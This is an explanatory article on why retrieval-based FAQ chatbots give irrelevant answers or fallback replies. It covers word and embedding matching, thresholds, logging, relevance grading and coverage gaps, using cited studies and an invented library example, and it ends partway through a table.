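# How retrieval-based question-answering chatbots fail: irrelevant answers, missing answers and retrieval errors

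## How a chatbot finds a stored answer

A retrieval-based question-answering chatbot answers users by searching a database of answers that people wrote in advance. Each entry in the database is usually a question and its answer, like an item on a website's "frequently asked questions" (FAQ) page. When a user types a question, the chatbot gives each entry a match score for its similarity to the question and ranks the entries by score. This process is called retrieval. If the top score reaches a set minimum, called the threshold, the chatbot returns that entry's answer. Otherwise, it gives a fallback reply such as "I don't know".

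Such chatbots suit organisations that are often asked the same questions. GovTech (2019), the Singapore government's technology agency, traces its chatbot Ask Jamie to a survey in which about half the queries from visitors to government agencies were general enquiries. The method goes back at least to the 1990s. *Natural Language Processing in the FAQ Finder System*, by Burke, Hammond and colleagues, describes a program that took a question in plain English and looked for a similar one in 187 FAQ files, many of them from internet discussion groups.

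Some vendors are moving away from chatbots that rely only on stored answers. Microsoft will retire its stored-answer service, custom question answering, on 31 March 2029 and directs new projects to language models. But newer designs still use stored entries. QnABot, a chatbot kit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), first searches a bank of stored questions and searches other documents only when nothing in the bank matches.

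### Matching by shared words

The older way to compare a question with an entry is to look at the words they share. "How", "do" and "I" appear in many questions, so sharing them does little to narrow the search, while sharing "card" narrows it much more. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, argued that a match on a rare term should count for more than a match on a common one, and found that this weighting improved results considerably on three test collections.

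The usual name for the weight is inverse document frequency, or idf. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it for a word *t* as

idf(*t*) = log₁₀(*N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of texts in the database and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a database of four entries, a word that occurs in all four gets log₁₀(4/4) = 0 and drops out of the comparison. A word in two of the four gets 0.30, and a word in only one gets 0.60.

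The system multiplies each word's idf by a figure for how often the word occurs in the text. That turns the question and the entry into two lists of numbers, **q** and **e**, with one number for each word in the vocabulary. The match score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**q**, **e**) = (**q** · **e**) / (|**q**| × |**e**|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom line divides the result by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), so that an entry does not score higher just because it has more words.

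Jurafsky and Martin score four short texts against the query "sweet love". "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" scores 0.747. "Sweet sorrow" scores only 0.078 because the one word it shares with the query, "sweet", occurs in three of the four texts and so has an idf of only 0.125. Many systems use a refinement called BM25, which has adjustable settings for how much repeated words count and how far to correct for text length.

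Word matching fails when the user and the entry's author choose different words, which Jurafsky and Martin call the vocabulary mismatch problem. Early developers dealt with it by hand or with dictionaries. In *Automated FAQ Answering*, Sneiders gave every entry its own small lexicon, and in one example the keyword "relationship" needed 26 forms, from "link" to "associating". FAQ Finder improved its retrieval by using WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to connect "ex-husband" in a user's question with "ex-spouse" in a stored one. Burke and colleagues tested the program on questions from its logs that had an answer in its files. The full system retrieved a right answer 67% of the time, compared with 58% for word statistics alone. A retrieval counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short list of results, which is easier than getting the answer right in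 a single reply, as most chatbots must.

### Matching by embeddings

Newer systems mostly avoid the problem by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. No single number stands for a word, and two questions can have similar lists without sharing any keyword. AWS's *Semantic question matching using text embeddings LLM* gives the example of "Where does the president live?", which matches a stored question about the address of the White House.

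If embeddings had only two numbers, and a question came out as (3, 4) and an entry as (4, 3), the numerator of the cosine formula would be 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the denominator would be 5×5 = 25 and the match score would be 24/25 = 0.96. An entry at (4, −3) would score 0, because 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0.

The chatbot can compute the embeddings of all its entries ahead of time, so it only has to process the user's question when it arrives. This is fast but somewhat less accurate, because the network never processes the question and an entry together. A common compromise is to add a second step, called reranking, in which a slower model processes the question together with each of the top few candidates and scores them again.

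Results also depend on which text the chatbot compares the question with. Marcel, a chatbot for applicants to Marburg University, has 36 curated questions, each linked to one or more pages of the university's website. Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Marcel*, tested it on questions from real student e-mails. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first correct page is at the top of the ranking, ½ if it is second, ⅓ if it is third, and so on, then averages the points. BM25 combined with embeddings of the web pages scored 0.40. Replacing the page embeddings with a match against the 36 curated questions raised the score to 0.70. Adding a general-purpose reranker then lowered it to 0.48.

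### Ranking, threshold and reply

Once every entry has a score, the chatbot sorts the entries by score and shows the top one only if it meets the threshold. Burke and colleagues called the threshold the "minimum allowable match score". The idea has changed little since, but the values vary a lot between systems. QnABot's default is 0.7 for a match on the stored question. *Bootstrapping a User-Centered Task-Oriented Dialogue System* (2022) used 0.75 for TacoBot, a cooking and household assistant. *TruthBot* (2021), on a chatbot that answers questions about topics such as COVID-19, used 0.85, while *Generate-then-Retrieve* (2023), on FAQ search in product search, arrived at 0.6 for one of the models it tested. Microsoft recommends 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 for most projects but sets the default to 0, so that every possible answer comes back.

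A match score of 0.7 can mean different things in different systems, and AWS advises operators to adjust the value to suit their embedding model and their own tests. The score measures how similar two texts are, not the probability that the answer is right. The design relies on what Jurafsky and Martin call a "simplifying assumption", that a text resembling the question is more likely to be relevant to it.

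If the best match scores below the threshold, the simplest systems immediately send the fallback reply. Microsoft's *Change default answer for custom question answering* gives the default wording as "No good match found in KB" (knowledge base), which operators can replace with something friendlier. Other systems try other methods first. Depending on its settings, QnABot compares the question with the text of the stored answers, then searches a separate document index, and sends the fallback reply only if these fail. Ask Jamie can pass a hard question and the conversation so far to a member of staff.

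Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses the same search but changes the last step. The system retrieves the best-matching passages and puts them into a prompt with the user's question, and a large language model writes the reply from them. The user therefore reads newly written text. The language model, as well as a threshold, may determine whether the chatbot answers or declines. Marcel, for example, is a RAG chatbot whose developers instruct the model to answer only if the retrieved pages contain enough information, and otherwise to give a fallback reply.

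### An invented example: the library chatbot

The library below is invented, and so are its entries and scores. Its chatbot uses embeddings, has a threshold of 0.60, and returns the stored answer word for word. The database holds four entries:

- E1: How do I renew a borrowed book? (The answer covers printed books only.)
- E2: How do I renew my library card?
- E3: What are the opening hours?
- E4: How do I book a meeting room?

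Five users each ask one question.

| User's question | Top match scores | What the chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| When do you close on Saturday? | E3: 0.82 | The opening hours |
| How do I renew my card for borrowing books? | E1: 0.78; E2: 0.74 | How to renew a borrowed book |
| My card has run out, what now? | E2: 0.55 | "Sorry, I don't know." |
| Can I renew an e-book? | E1: 0.86 | How to renew a borrowed book |
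| Who won the football? | 0.12 at best | "Sorry, I don't know." |

The embeddings match the Saturday question to E3 even though the two share no useful words. The user who wants to renew a card also mentions borrowing and books, which puts E1 ahead of E2 by 0.04. "My card has run out" is also about renewing a card, but its wording differs enough from the stored question to leave E2 just under the threshold. The e-book question gets the highest score in the table, but the user gets instructions for printed books. The database has no entry on e-books or football.

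### What the log must hold

To find out later why a user got a particular reply, the library's staff need a log, the stored record of each exchange. For every question it should contain:

- The question as the user typed it. Some chatbots search with a different text: QnABot can translate a question first, or have a language model turn it into a search query. In that case the log needs both versions.
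- The top candidates with their scores, including those the chatbot did not return. Without E2's 0.74, nobody reading the log could tell that the card entry came a close second. Without the 0.55, the question about the expired card would look just like the one about football.
- The version of the database at that moment. If the library adds an e-book entry on Monday, anyone who checks Friday's conversation on Tuesday will find an entry that did not exist when the user asked. The threshold and the name of the embedding model belong here as well, since a change to either can change which reply the user gets.
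- The reply as it appeared on the screen. With RAG, the stored text alone is not enough to reconstruct it.
- Any rating the user gave, such as a thumbs up or down.
- The user's next message. Someone who gets the book instructions and then types "no, my library card" has told the staff what the first question meant.

Ordinary logging covers only part of this. According to AWS's *Tuning, testing, and troubleshooting*, QnABot records everything users say to it and has a dashboard for unmatched questions and for good and bad ratings. Microsoft's sample query for reading its service's chat logs lists the question, the answer, the score and an identifier for the knowledge base, but not the lower-ranked answers or the database version.

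OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, comes closer because its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the search text and for the retrieved documents with their scores. Developers have to switch both fields on, and the search text field carries a warning that it may contain sensitive information. The full list of fields, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, includes a conversation identifier, which can link a question to the message that followed. It also has a field that identifies the data source but no separate one for the source's version, so a library using the standard would have to add one. Some vendors do track versions. Pinecone, which sells databases for embeddings, breaks down traffic and quality by published version.

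## Irrelevant answers: one symptom with several causes

An irrelevant answer is a reply that does not address the user's question. Anyone who has the question and the reply can apply this definition without knowing what is in the database or how the search works. Fallback replies are a separate category because they do not attempt an answer.

Many replies that annoy users are relevant. Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot when the library closes on Saturday and gets last winter's hours. The answer is outdated but relevant. So is an answer that covers the main building but omits the branches, or the unwelcome answer that the library is closed all weekend. Better retrieval would not help with any of these, because the chatbot has already found the entry on opening hours. *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?* (2024), a study of a Dutch customer-support chatbot, makes a similar distinction by dividing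 correctness into relatedness, completeness and truthfulness, of which last winter's hours fail only the last.

Relevance also differs from helpfulness. *Investigating the user experience of customer service chatbot interaction* (2021), by Følstad and Taylor, sets out a method for analysing chatbot conversations that assesses the relevance of each reply separately from the helpfulness of the whole dialogue. *User Interactions With a Municipality Chatbot* (2023) applied this method to 2,663 dialogues from six Norwegian municipalities. It classed 68% of the chatbot's replies as relevant and found that in 66% of the dialogues the chatbot offered help that the user probably went on to use.

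### A four-point scale

A reply can address a question to a greater or lesser degree. In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*, Traum, Georgila and colleagues (2015) graded replies from New Dimensions in Testimony. In that project, people ask questions of a recorded Holocaust survivor, Pinchas Gutter, and a program chooses which of his recorded statements to play. The grading scale has four points, shown here with examples from the library.

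| Score | Meaning | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Directly addresses the question | "When do you close on Saturday?" gets the opening hours |
| 3 | Addresses it indirectly, or adds irrelevant material | The same question gets the opening hours and a history of the building |
| 2 | Does not address it, but is on a related topic | "How do I renew my card for borrowing books?" gets instructions for renewing a book |
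| 1 | Irrelevant | "Who won the football?" gets the opening hours |

The project accepted replies that scored 3 or 4 as appropriate, so an irrelevant answer is one that scored 1 or 2. Of 3,737 question-reply pairs, 1,838 (about half) scored 3 or 4. This is not the program's success rate, because the pairs included every statement that any of several trial versions had scored above its threshold, while a visitor would have heard only one statement per question.

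A reply that scores 2 may do more harm than one that scores 1. A user who asks about renewing an e-book and gets the instructions for printed books may try to follow them, whereas a user who asks about football and gets the opening hours can see at once that the reply is irrelevant.

The e-book reply is also the hardest of the library's replies to grade. It looks like a 2, because the instructions do not apply to e-books. But if the stored answer begins "For printed books only", a generous rater could reason that it implies e-books work differently and give it a 3, which would count as relevant.

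### How far people agree

In *A Semi-Automated FAQ Retrieval System for HIV/AIDS*, Thuma (2015) compared two groups of judges. In Botswana, 85 people wrote 957 questions about HIV/AIDS as text messages before seeing the 205 entries in the database. They then searched the database and marked the entries that were relevant or slightly relevant to their own questions. Later, 117 paid crowdworkers recruited online judged 19,029 pairs of a question and an entry. Thuma counted "slightly relevant" as relevant for both groups.

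The crowdworkers agreed with one another 90.33% of the time. Raw percentages like this can flatter the judges, though. Most entries are plainly irrelevant to most questions, so two people who answer "irrelevant" nearly every time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Thuma compared the two groups' judgements as follows:

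| | Botswana: relevant | Botswana: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers: relevant | 2,586 | 2,750 |
| Crowdworkers: not relevant | 206 | 51,545 |

The groups agree on 94.8% of these judgements, but chance alone would give 86.7%. Kappa is (0.9482 − 0.8668) / (1 − 0.8668) = 0.611, which Thuma describes as fair to good. This is probably a little high, because the four counts add up to three times the number of pairs, although the 2,792 relevant entries from Botswana appear only once each. Reducing the bottom-right count to bring the total to 19,029 lowers kappa to about 0.55, still within Thuma's fair-to-good range.

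Almost all of the disagreement was over entries that only the crowdworkers accepted. They accepted 93% of the entries that the Botswana participants had marked, and 2,750 that the participants had not. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the Botswana participants marked only what they thought relevant, and any entry they overlooked counted as irrelevant. How strictly people judge relevance also matters. Some of the Botswana participants who asked how to avoid HIV marked the entry "How can you get infected with HIV?" as relevant, while others called it only slightly relevant. The entry lists the routes of infection but leaves readers to work out the precautions.

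Judges can also infer different needs from the same short query. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) describes two people judging search results for a query about an airport near Paris. One rejected most documents that lacked travel details, while the other required at least the airport's location relative to Paris.

Judges agree more easily on clearly irrelevant documents. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Portuguese-language collection for testing search systems, the judges were unanimous on 54% of 812 query-document pairs. They unanimously rated the document irrelevant in 45% of all pairs, and "relevant" or "partially relevant" in only about 9%.

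Agreement can be lower still when people judge replies inside a conversation. For *Fatal or not?* (2015), Higashinaka, Mizukami and colleagues asked 24 annotators to read 100 dialogues with a Japanese chatbot built for small talk. The annotators labelled each chatbot reply "not a breakdown", "possible breakdown" or "breakdown", according to how hard it would be to continue the conversation. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.276 with all three labels and 0.396 with the last two merged. In one dialogue, a user asked whether the chatbot knew what film would be on television on Friday night, and it replied, "Yes, yes." Four annotators saw no breakdown, eleven a possible one and nine a definite one.

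These figures probably understate how well people can agree about a library's FAQ chatbot. A breakdown is a vaguer idea than an irrelevant answer, small talk has looser rules than a request for information, and the researchers avoided strict guidelines because they wanted to discover new kinds of error. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports moderate agreement among three people who rated 100 replies from a working RAG chatbot, a system closer to the library's. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.50 for answer relevance and 0.60 for retrieval quality.

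Fixed instructions seem to help annotators agree. In *ragR* (2026), which presents software for building and testing RAG systems, two annotators followed a set protocol and agreed on at least 95.3% of items in every test. The paper also shows why it helps to report the raw percentage alongside kappa. In one test, the annotators disagreed on only 1 of 30 statements, but kappa was 0 because one of them had given every statement the same label. A library whose chatbot gives mostly good answers could run into the same problem.

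### Judging the reply and guessing the cause

People find it harder to say why a reply went wrong than to say that it did. In *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015) had three annotators label each of 580 faulty chatbot replies using 16 error types. Agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.239. The annotators most often confused "non-understanding" with "no relevance". Some decided that the chatbot had failed to understand the user, while others noted only that its reply was unrelated to what the user had written.

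Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, improved agreement between annotators by tying more of the labels to what a reader can see. Their label "ignore question" applies when a reply lacks the kind of content the question calls for, such as a place name after "In which prefecture is Yokosuka?" On a new set of 599 replies, agreement (kappa) was 0.567 for two experts and 0.488 for ten crowdworkers. When the same people labelled the same replies with the older scheme, kappa was 0.186 and 0.206. Many replies that annotators had labelled "non-understanding" were now reliably labelled "ignore question".

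The same division of labour suits a chatbot with stored answers. A rater can grade a reply from the conversation alone, but finding the cause of an irrelevant reply also requires checking whether the database contains an answer.

### Five outcomes

Every exchange has one of five possible outcomes, depending on whether any entry answers the user's question and what the chatbot did. The library's five users provide one example of each.

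| | Returned a right entry | Returned another entry | Gave the fallback reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry answers the question | Right answer: "When do you close on Saturday?" | Retrieval error: "How do I renew my card for borrowing books?" | Needless refusal: "My card has run out, what now?" |
| No entry answers the question | Not possible | False match: "Can I renew an e-book?" | Correct refusal: "Who won the football?" |

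Both outcomes in the bottom row involve a missing answer, which means that no entry in the database answers the user's question. The chatbot is then correct to refuse, even if the question is reasonable. For example, it would have been correct to decline the e-book question, though the library might still want to write an entry on e-books.

Two users got the same text, one through a retrieval error and the other through a false match, although the database held a right answer for only one of them. Two other users got "Sorry, I don't know," and again the database held a right answer for only one. The match scores would not have distinguished these cases either, because the false match had the highest score of the five.

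Where an exchange belongs in the table depends on how strictly someone judges relevance. If the generous rater is right that the printed-book entry indirectly answers the e-book question, the false match becomes a right answer. Similarly, an incomplete list of acceptable entries makes some good replies look like retrieval errors. Many of Gutter's statements overlap, so one question can have several good replies. Traum and colleagues took care to account for this in their answer key for 400 test questions, which linked each question to 4.6 statements on average, compared with about 1.4 in the data they used to train the program.

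All 400 of those questions had at least one suitable statement, so the test covers only the top row of the table. With accurate transcripts of the questions, about 66% got an appropriate statement (right answers), 14% got an inappropriate one (retrieval errors), and 20% fell below the threshold and got a fallback reply (needless refusals). The test does not show how often the program would play a statement to someone whose question had no recorded answer, and Traum and colleagues point out that they did not set out to measure this.

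### A month of 1,000 questions

Suppose the library's chatbot receives 1,000 questions in a month, and the staff check every one against the database. The numbers are invented.

| | Right entry | Another entry | Fallback reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entry answers the question | 640 | 100 | 60 | 800 |
| No entry answers the question | – | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 640 | 230 | 130 | 1,000 |

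Three common measures cover different parts of this table. Coverage is the share of questions that some entry answers, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of those 800 for which the chatbot returned a correct entry, here 640, or also 80%. Rejection is the share of the 200 unanswerable questions that got the fallback reply. At 70 of 200, or 35%, it is by far the lowest of the three.

Users saw 230 irrelevant answers and 130 fallback replies, but not their causes. Of the irrelevant answers, 100 were retrieval errors and 130 came from missing answers. Of the fallback replies, 60 were needless. These counts assume that a wrong entry is always irrelevant and a right one always relevant, which will not always be true of real replies. A staff member who had only the conversations and guessed "missing answer" every time would be right about 57% of the irrelevant answers and 54% of the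 fallback replies.

Misjudging the cause of irrelevant answers wastes work. If the staff wrote a new entry for each of the 230 irrelevant answers, 100 of the new entries would nearly duplicate existing ones and could make later searches harder. If they spent the month improving the ranking instead, they could fix at most those 100, because better ranking can't retrieve an answer that nobody has written.

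They could not see this from the totals in the bottom row. A second library could have the same totals: 640 right answers, 230 irrelevant ones and 130 fallback replies. Suppose its database answers 960 of the 1,000 questions, but the chatbot returns the wrong entry for 220 of them and declines another 100. Of the 40 questions with no stored answer, 10 get an entry anyway and 30 get the fallback reply. Users of the two chatbots would have the same complaints. The second library has very few missing answers to write, but its search fails on a third of the questions it could answer. In the first library, more than half of the irrelevant answers come from gaps in the database.

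## Missing answers: questions the database does not cover

Whether a question's answer counts as missing depends on what the database held when the user asked, because staff keep adding, changing and deleting entries. When Sneiders tested an FAQ system on questions from its own log, only 17 of more than 80 were suitable. Sneiders left out duplicates and misspelt questions. Sneiders also left out questions whose answers were not in the database when users asked them, because the test would have counted these as failures of the matching method.

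Someone has to search the whole database to establish that an answer is missing, because the chatbot may have failed to retrieve an existing entry. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a RAG chatbot at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, a US supercomputing centre. The system first checks whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer the question. If they were not, it searches all the documentation again with rewritten queries, using both word matching and embeddings, and reports a gap only if this search also fails. Even then, the answer could be there in words that none of the queries caught. The library's staff can read all four of their entries to check, but in a database with thousands of entries, "missing" usually means "not found after a thorough search".

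### Outside the subject, inside it, or partly covered

Some questions, like the one about football, are outside the chatbot's subject, and the organisation may not want to answer them. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, is designed to decline questions about anything beyond government guidance, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users can't always tell which questions are outside the subject. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) looks at a chatbot for city services in the Atlanta area, where one city's chatbot cannot handle requests for a neighbouring city. An entry that tells people which office to contact would help them more than a bare refusal.

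Other questions are on topic, but the database does not contain the answer. When applicants began using Marcel, Marburg University's chatbot, Trienes and colleagues found that some answers were missing only from its database, while others were missing from the university's website too. If the website has the answer, copying the page into the database is enough, but otherwise someone at the university has to write one.

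Adding entries to the database cannot fill every gap within its subject. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), on customer support, distinguishes missing general rules from missing facts about a particular customer. The library could write an entry on its fines, but to answer whether a particular user's book is overdue, the chatbot needs access to that user's account.

The database may also cover only part of a question. If someone asks, "When do you close on Saturday, and can I park there?", E3 gives the opening hours, but no entry covers parking. Jiang and colleagues split such questions into separate requirements and mark the essential ones. The documentation covers the question only if it meets every essential requirement. The system marks these before it knows which ones the documentation meets, so it can't call a requirement inessential just because the answer is missing.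 Under this rule, the Saturday question counts as a missing answer if the user needs to park, and the staff only have to write the parking answer.

### When does a general entry count as an answer?

"Can I renew an e-book?" is harder to place, because E1 explains how to renew a borrowed book and an e-book is arguably a borrowed book. Whether E1 answers the question depends on its exact wording and on how the library works. In the invented library, the answer covers printed books only, but it could have been written in several ways:

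| Stored answer in E1 | Does it answer "Can I renew an e-book?" |
|---|---|
| "Log in and press Renew next to any item", and this works for e-books | Yes, although it does not mention e-books |
| "Log in and press Renew. You cannot renew e-books." | Yes, and the answer is no |
| "For printed books only: log in and press Renew." | No. The user still doesn't know whether e-books can be renewed |
| "Log in and press Renew", but this works only for printed books | No, although it appears to |

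A workable rule is that an entry answers a question if it is true of the user's case and gives the user what they asked for without a further search. A general entry can do this without naming the specific case. Reading the database is not always enough to judge whether an entry answers the question. In the last row, only someone who knows the library's system could tell that the entry is wrong for e-books.

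The New Dimensions in Testimony project, which recorded the Holocaust survivor Pinchas Gutter, applied a similarly strict standard. Artstein, Leuski and colleagues report in *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* that four visitors independently asked Gutter, "Where do you live now?" He had mentioned his home in several recorded statements, but none answered the question directly, so the researchers treated this as a gap and recorded a new answer.

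A question can also be more general than the entry it retrieves. *Dr. Tux* (Philip, Jog and Upasani, 2018) describes a question-answering system for users of the Ubuntu operating system, built from about 150,000 forum questions. When someone asked about an overheating laptop, the system returned advice for Acer laptops, which might not help the owner of another make. Philip and colleagues had planned to grade replies as acceptable or unacceptable, but they added a "fair" grade because of cases like this. Of 50 test replies, 15 were acceptable, 21 fair and 14 unacceptable. The success rate is therefore 30%, or 72% if fair replies count as successes.

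A chatbot can give a half-right reply even when its database contains a better one. After Philip and colleagues changed how the system compared questions, 30 of the 50 replies were acceptable and only 11 were fair. The database had evidently already contained better entries for some of the questions.

### What people in Botswana asked

Thuma's study of HIV/AIDS questions in Botswana measured how much of a real set of entries matched what people wanted to know. The 205 entries came from a Ministry of Health booklet that operators at a national call centre used to answer callers. Thuma recruited 85 participants across Gaborone, who all used basic mobile phones. Given some example topics, they had 20 minutes to write at least ten questions each. They had not seen the booklet, so they could not borrow its wording or limit their questions to what it covered.

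They then spent 40 minutes looking for answers to their own questions. A search page showed them 20 entries for each query. In case the search had missed something, they also looked through the printed booklet chapter that seemed most likely to contain the answer.

Of the 957 questions, 750 (78%) had at least one relevant or slightly relevant entry in the database. The other 207 had none, although all of them were about HIV/AIDS, the database's subject. More than a third of the entries (74 of 205) matched none of the questions. Interest was concentrated on a few topics. Three of the booklet's eleven chapters hold about half the entries but received 77% of the matches.

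The true coverage could be higher or lower than 78%. Thuma counted slightly relevant entries as answers, and these made up 54% of all matches, so a stricter rule would probably have left more questions unanswered. But participants may have missed answers that were in the booklet by overlooking entries or opening the wrong chapter. They also wrote their questions on request, so the mix of questions may differ from what worried callers would ask the call centre.

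Sneiders had already explained that such collections have gaps because the people who write an FAQ list do not know what users will ask. They can only answer the questions they think of in advance. In the Botswana study, the result was 207 questions that the booklet did not cover and 74 entries that nobody needed. The unused entries may still be useful, since 85 people from one city can't represent everyone who might call. Vocabulary mismatch, the other weakness Thuma takes from Sneiders, only makes an existing answer harder to find.

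### Recording more answers from Pinchas Gutter

In Botswana, participants had to find the answers themselves, with help from a search program. In New Dimensions in Testimony, before the project used an automatic system to select Gutter's statements, four trained operators selected them, usually working in pairs, while visitors talked to his image on a screen. Using operators limited the effect of bad automatic choices on the conversation, and therefore on what visitors asked next.

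To prepare for the first recording, museum staff and other experts listed 99 common questions, and an audience in New Jersey, mostly students, wrote another 746 on note cards after seeing a film about Gutter. Five days of interviews in March 2014 produced 1,420 clips. That summer, about 120 visitors spoke to the recordings and made 1,294 utterances (remarks or requests). Two of the operators later went through the transcripts, without the time pressure of a live conversation, and matched each utterance to a suitable statement or marked it "can't answer".

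The recordings contained a direct response to 756 utterances (58%) and none to 376 (29%). They partly covered another 21, usually because the visitor had asked about more than one thing. A technical error left the remaining 141 without a label, so Artstein and colleagues write "at least 58%". The recordings fully addressed 66% of the labeled utterances.

Coverage also depended on where the questions came from. The recordings directly addressed 74% of the questions on the experts' list but only 49% of the note-card questions, although the team had used both to plan the interviews. In an earlier check of 738 visitor utterances, only 29% were essentially the same as a question on the experts' list. Another 42% were different questions, and the rest, such as "thank you", were not questions. A team that tested only on the experts' list would have overestimated how well its database served visitors.

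The team used visitors' unanswered questions to prepare the second recording, in August 2014. Many visitors had asked about Gutter's present life, his work and his children, which the first interviews had not covered in enough detail. Some wrongly assumed that he had moved to the United States, so he recorded a correction. The team also had a child ask naive questions so that Gutter would answer them sincerely. Two days of recording added 597 clips.

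The researchers then tested the enlarged collection on new visitors at a university and a museum. For every utterance, annotators picked out the best response from either recording:

| Source of the best response | 10 December | 15 January | 18 January | All three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 452 | 427 | 203 | 1,082 (65%) |
| Second recording | 187 | 214 | 129 | 530 (32%) |
| No direct response | 15 | 21 | 19 | 55 (3%) |
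| Total | 654 | 662 | 351 | 1,667 |

Even on the worst day, the two recordings together covered about 95% of utterances. In a draft written before this test, Artstein and colleagues had predicted that 20–30% would still have no direct answer. The first recording covered 65%, close to the 66% from the summer, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the new material, not from easier questions. But the annotators may have been more lenient this time because they were choosing the best available response to train the automatic system.

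The project's papers give different sizes for the collection. Artstein and colleagues count slightly more than 2,000 clips, including duplicates and retakes. Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *New Dimensions in Testimony*, state that "over 1700" statements could answer 95% of questions. Duplicates and retakes probably account for most of the difference. The 95% figure measures only coverage, not how often the automatic system found the right statement.

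### Unanswered questions in live chatbots

Figures from chatbots in public use are harder to interpret, because operators tend to report how many questions went unanswered rather than how many had no answer in the database. *UK's AI chatbot proves smarter but hits a fundamental tech wall* (2026), a secondary report on GOV.UK Chat's pilots, gives an answer rate of 88% for questions within the chatbot's subject. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reported after a limited release that over 7,800 people had asked more than 15,000 questions, and that the chatbot performed as well as it had in the recent pilot.

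Government guidance may still contain answers to some of the other 12% of questions. The government's account of the pilots describes users who received no answer because of how they had phrased their question. GOV.UK Chat can now ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, which would be pointless if the guidance never had an answer. A reply also doesn't prove that the guidance contained an answer, since a chatbot can reply with something irrelevant. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists "relevance and answer rate" as a single evaluation criterion, which also covers the correct handling of questions outside the subject. Identifying missing answers would require separate figures for each of these.

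Jiang and colleagues separated gaps in the documentation from retrieval failures for the supercomputing chatbot. In a test on questions from its users, they listed the facts a good answer needed and checked which were absent from the retrieved text. Of those absent facts, 76% were somewhere in the documentation. The other 24% were not, but some of these may not be real gaps, because the test used only part of the documentation available to the live chatbot.

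Counting whole exchanges gives a more even split. Among several hundred exchanges that an early version of the diagnostic system could not classify, an improved version attributed 150 to missing documentation and 147 to failed retrieval. The system does make mistakes, as it agreed with human experts on 123 of 150 exchanges. Still, both results suggest that staff who treat every unanswered question as a gap in the database will write many entries they already have.

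### Filling the gaps

To repair these gaps, staff first need a list of questions they have checked against the database, including those the chatbot answered without using the fallback reply. In the library's month of 1,000 questions, 200 had no stored answer, and 130 of those got an irrelevant entry instead. A report of unmatched questions would omit those 130.

The staff then group questions that need the same answer, so that one popular question isn't counted as thirty separate problems. Jiang and colleagues found 927 distinct opening questions in 1,229 conversations, and the most common appeared 33 times. Questions that revealed gaps in the documentation tended to repeat less often than questions about the current state of the machines, so simple totals understated the importance of these gaps.

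The next step is to rank the unanswered questions. For Gutter's second recording, the team generally treated any question from more than one visitor as important and used its own judgement for questions asked only once. Frequency alone is a poor guide when a mistake could cause serious harm. If a single wheelchair user asks the library how to leave the building in a fire, the library should add that answer before one about parking, even if more people ask about parking.

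The person writing a new entry may first have to find out the answer. In the customer-support process described in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, an editor who finds no documented answer asks the responsible team to clarify the rule and then records it. Answers can also come from human staff's replies. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes Vigil, a support system that stores a new question and answer when a human analyst resolves an issue it could not.

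*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a similar system at Amazon, where a program drafts a reply to each support ticket and compares it with the human engineer's. In one case, a customer's analysis job had vanished. The program offered plausible explanations from the documentation, but the engineer knew that maintenance had restarted the job and that restarted jobs had an undocumented time limit. The program logged the limit as a gap and could then draft a correction for a person to approve. In 43 days the system handled 499 tickets and found 92 gaps. The gaps did not necessarily all come from tickets, because the system also searched for them in other ways, such as inventing test questions.

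Finally, the staff test the program again. Masoero had it answer 35 of the tickets a second time after the repairs. A panel of language models preferred the new answer in 71.4% of cases, and human reviewers who did not know which answer was which preferred it in 74.3%. Because these same tickets had revealed the gaps, the test shows that the repairs worked for those customers, but not how many future questions they would cover.

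Jiang and colleagues added two controls when they tested a new page about AI coding assistants. They repeated the test without the page, to see how much the scores varied by chance, and they included 64 questions that the page could not help answer. With the page, the completeness of one language model's answers to the four relevant questions rose from 0.118 to 0.299, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the repeat without the page, it was 0.127. Scores on the other 64 questions hardly changed. Four questions are very few, but a library could use this design to check whether a new entry improves the relevant answers without making others worse.

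### Diminishing returns and near-duplicates

The first few new entries can make a large difference. Suppose the library's staff sort the month's 200 missing answers into the following invented groups and work down the list:

| Topic | Questions | New entries | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-book loans | 50 | 1 | 85% |
| Parking | 30 | 1 | 88% |
| Printing | 20 | 1 | 90% |
| Ten topics with two questions each | 20 | 10 | 92% |
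| Forty topics with one question each | 40 | 40 | 96% |
| Outside the subject | 40 | 0 | 96% |

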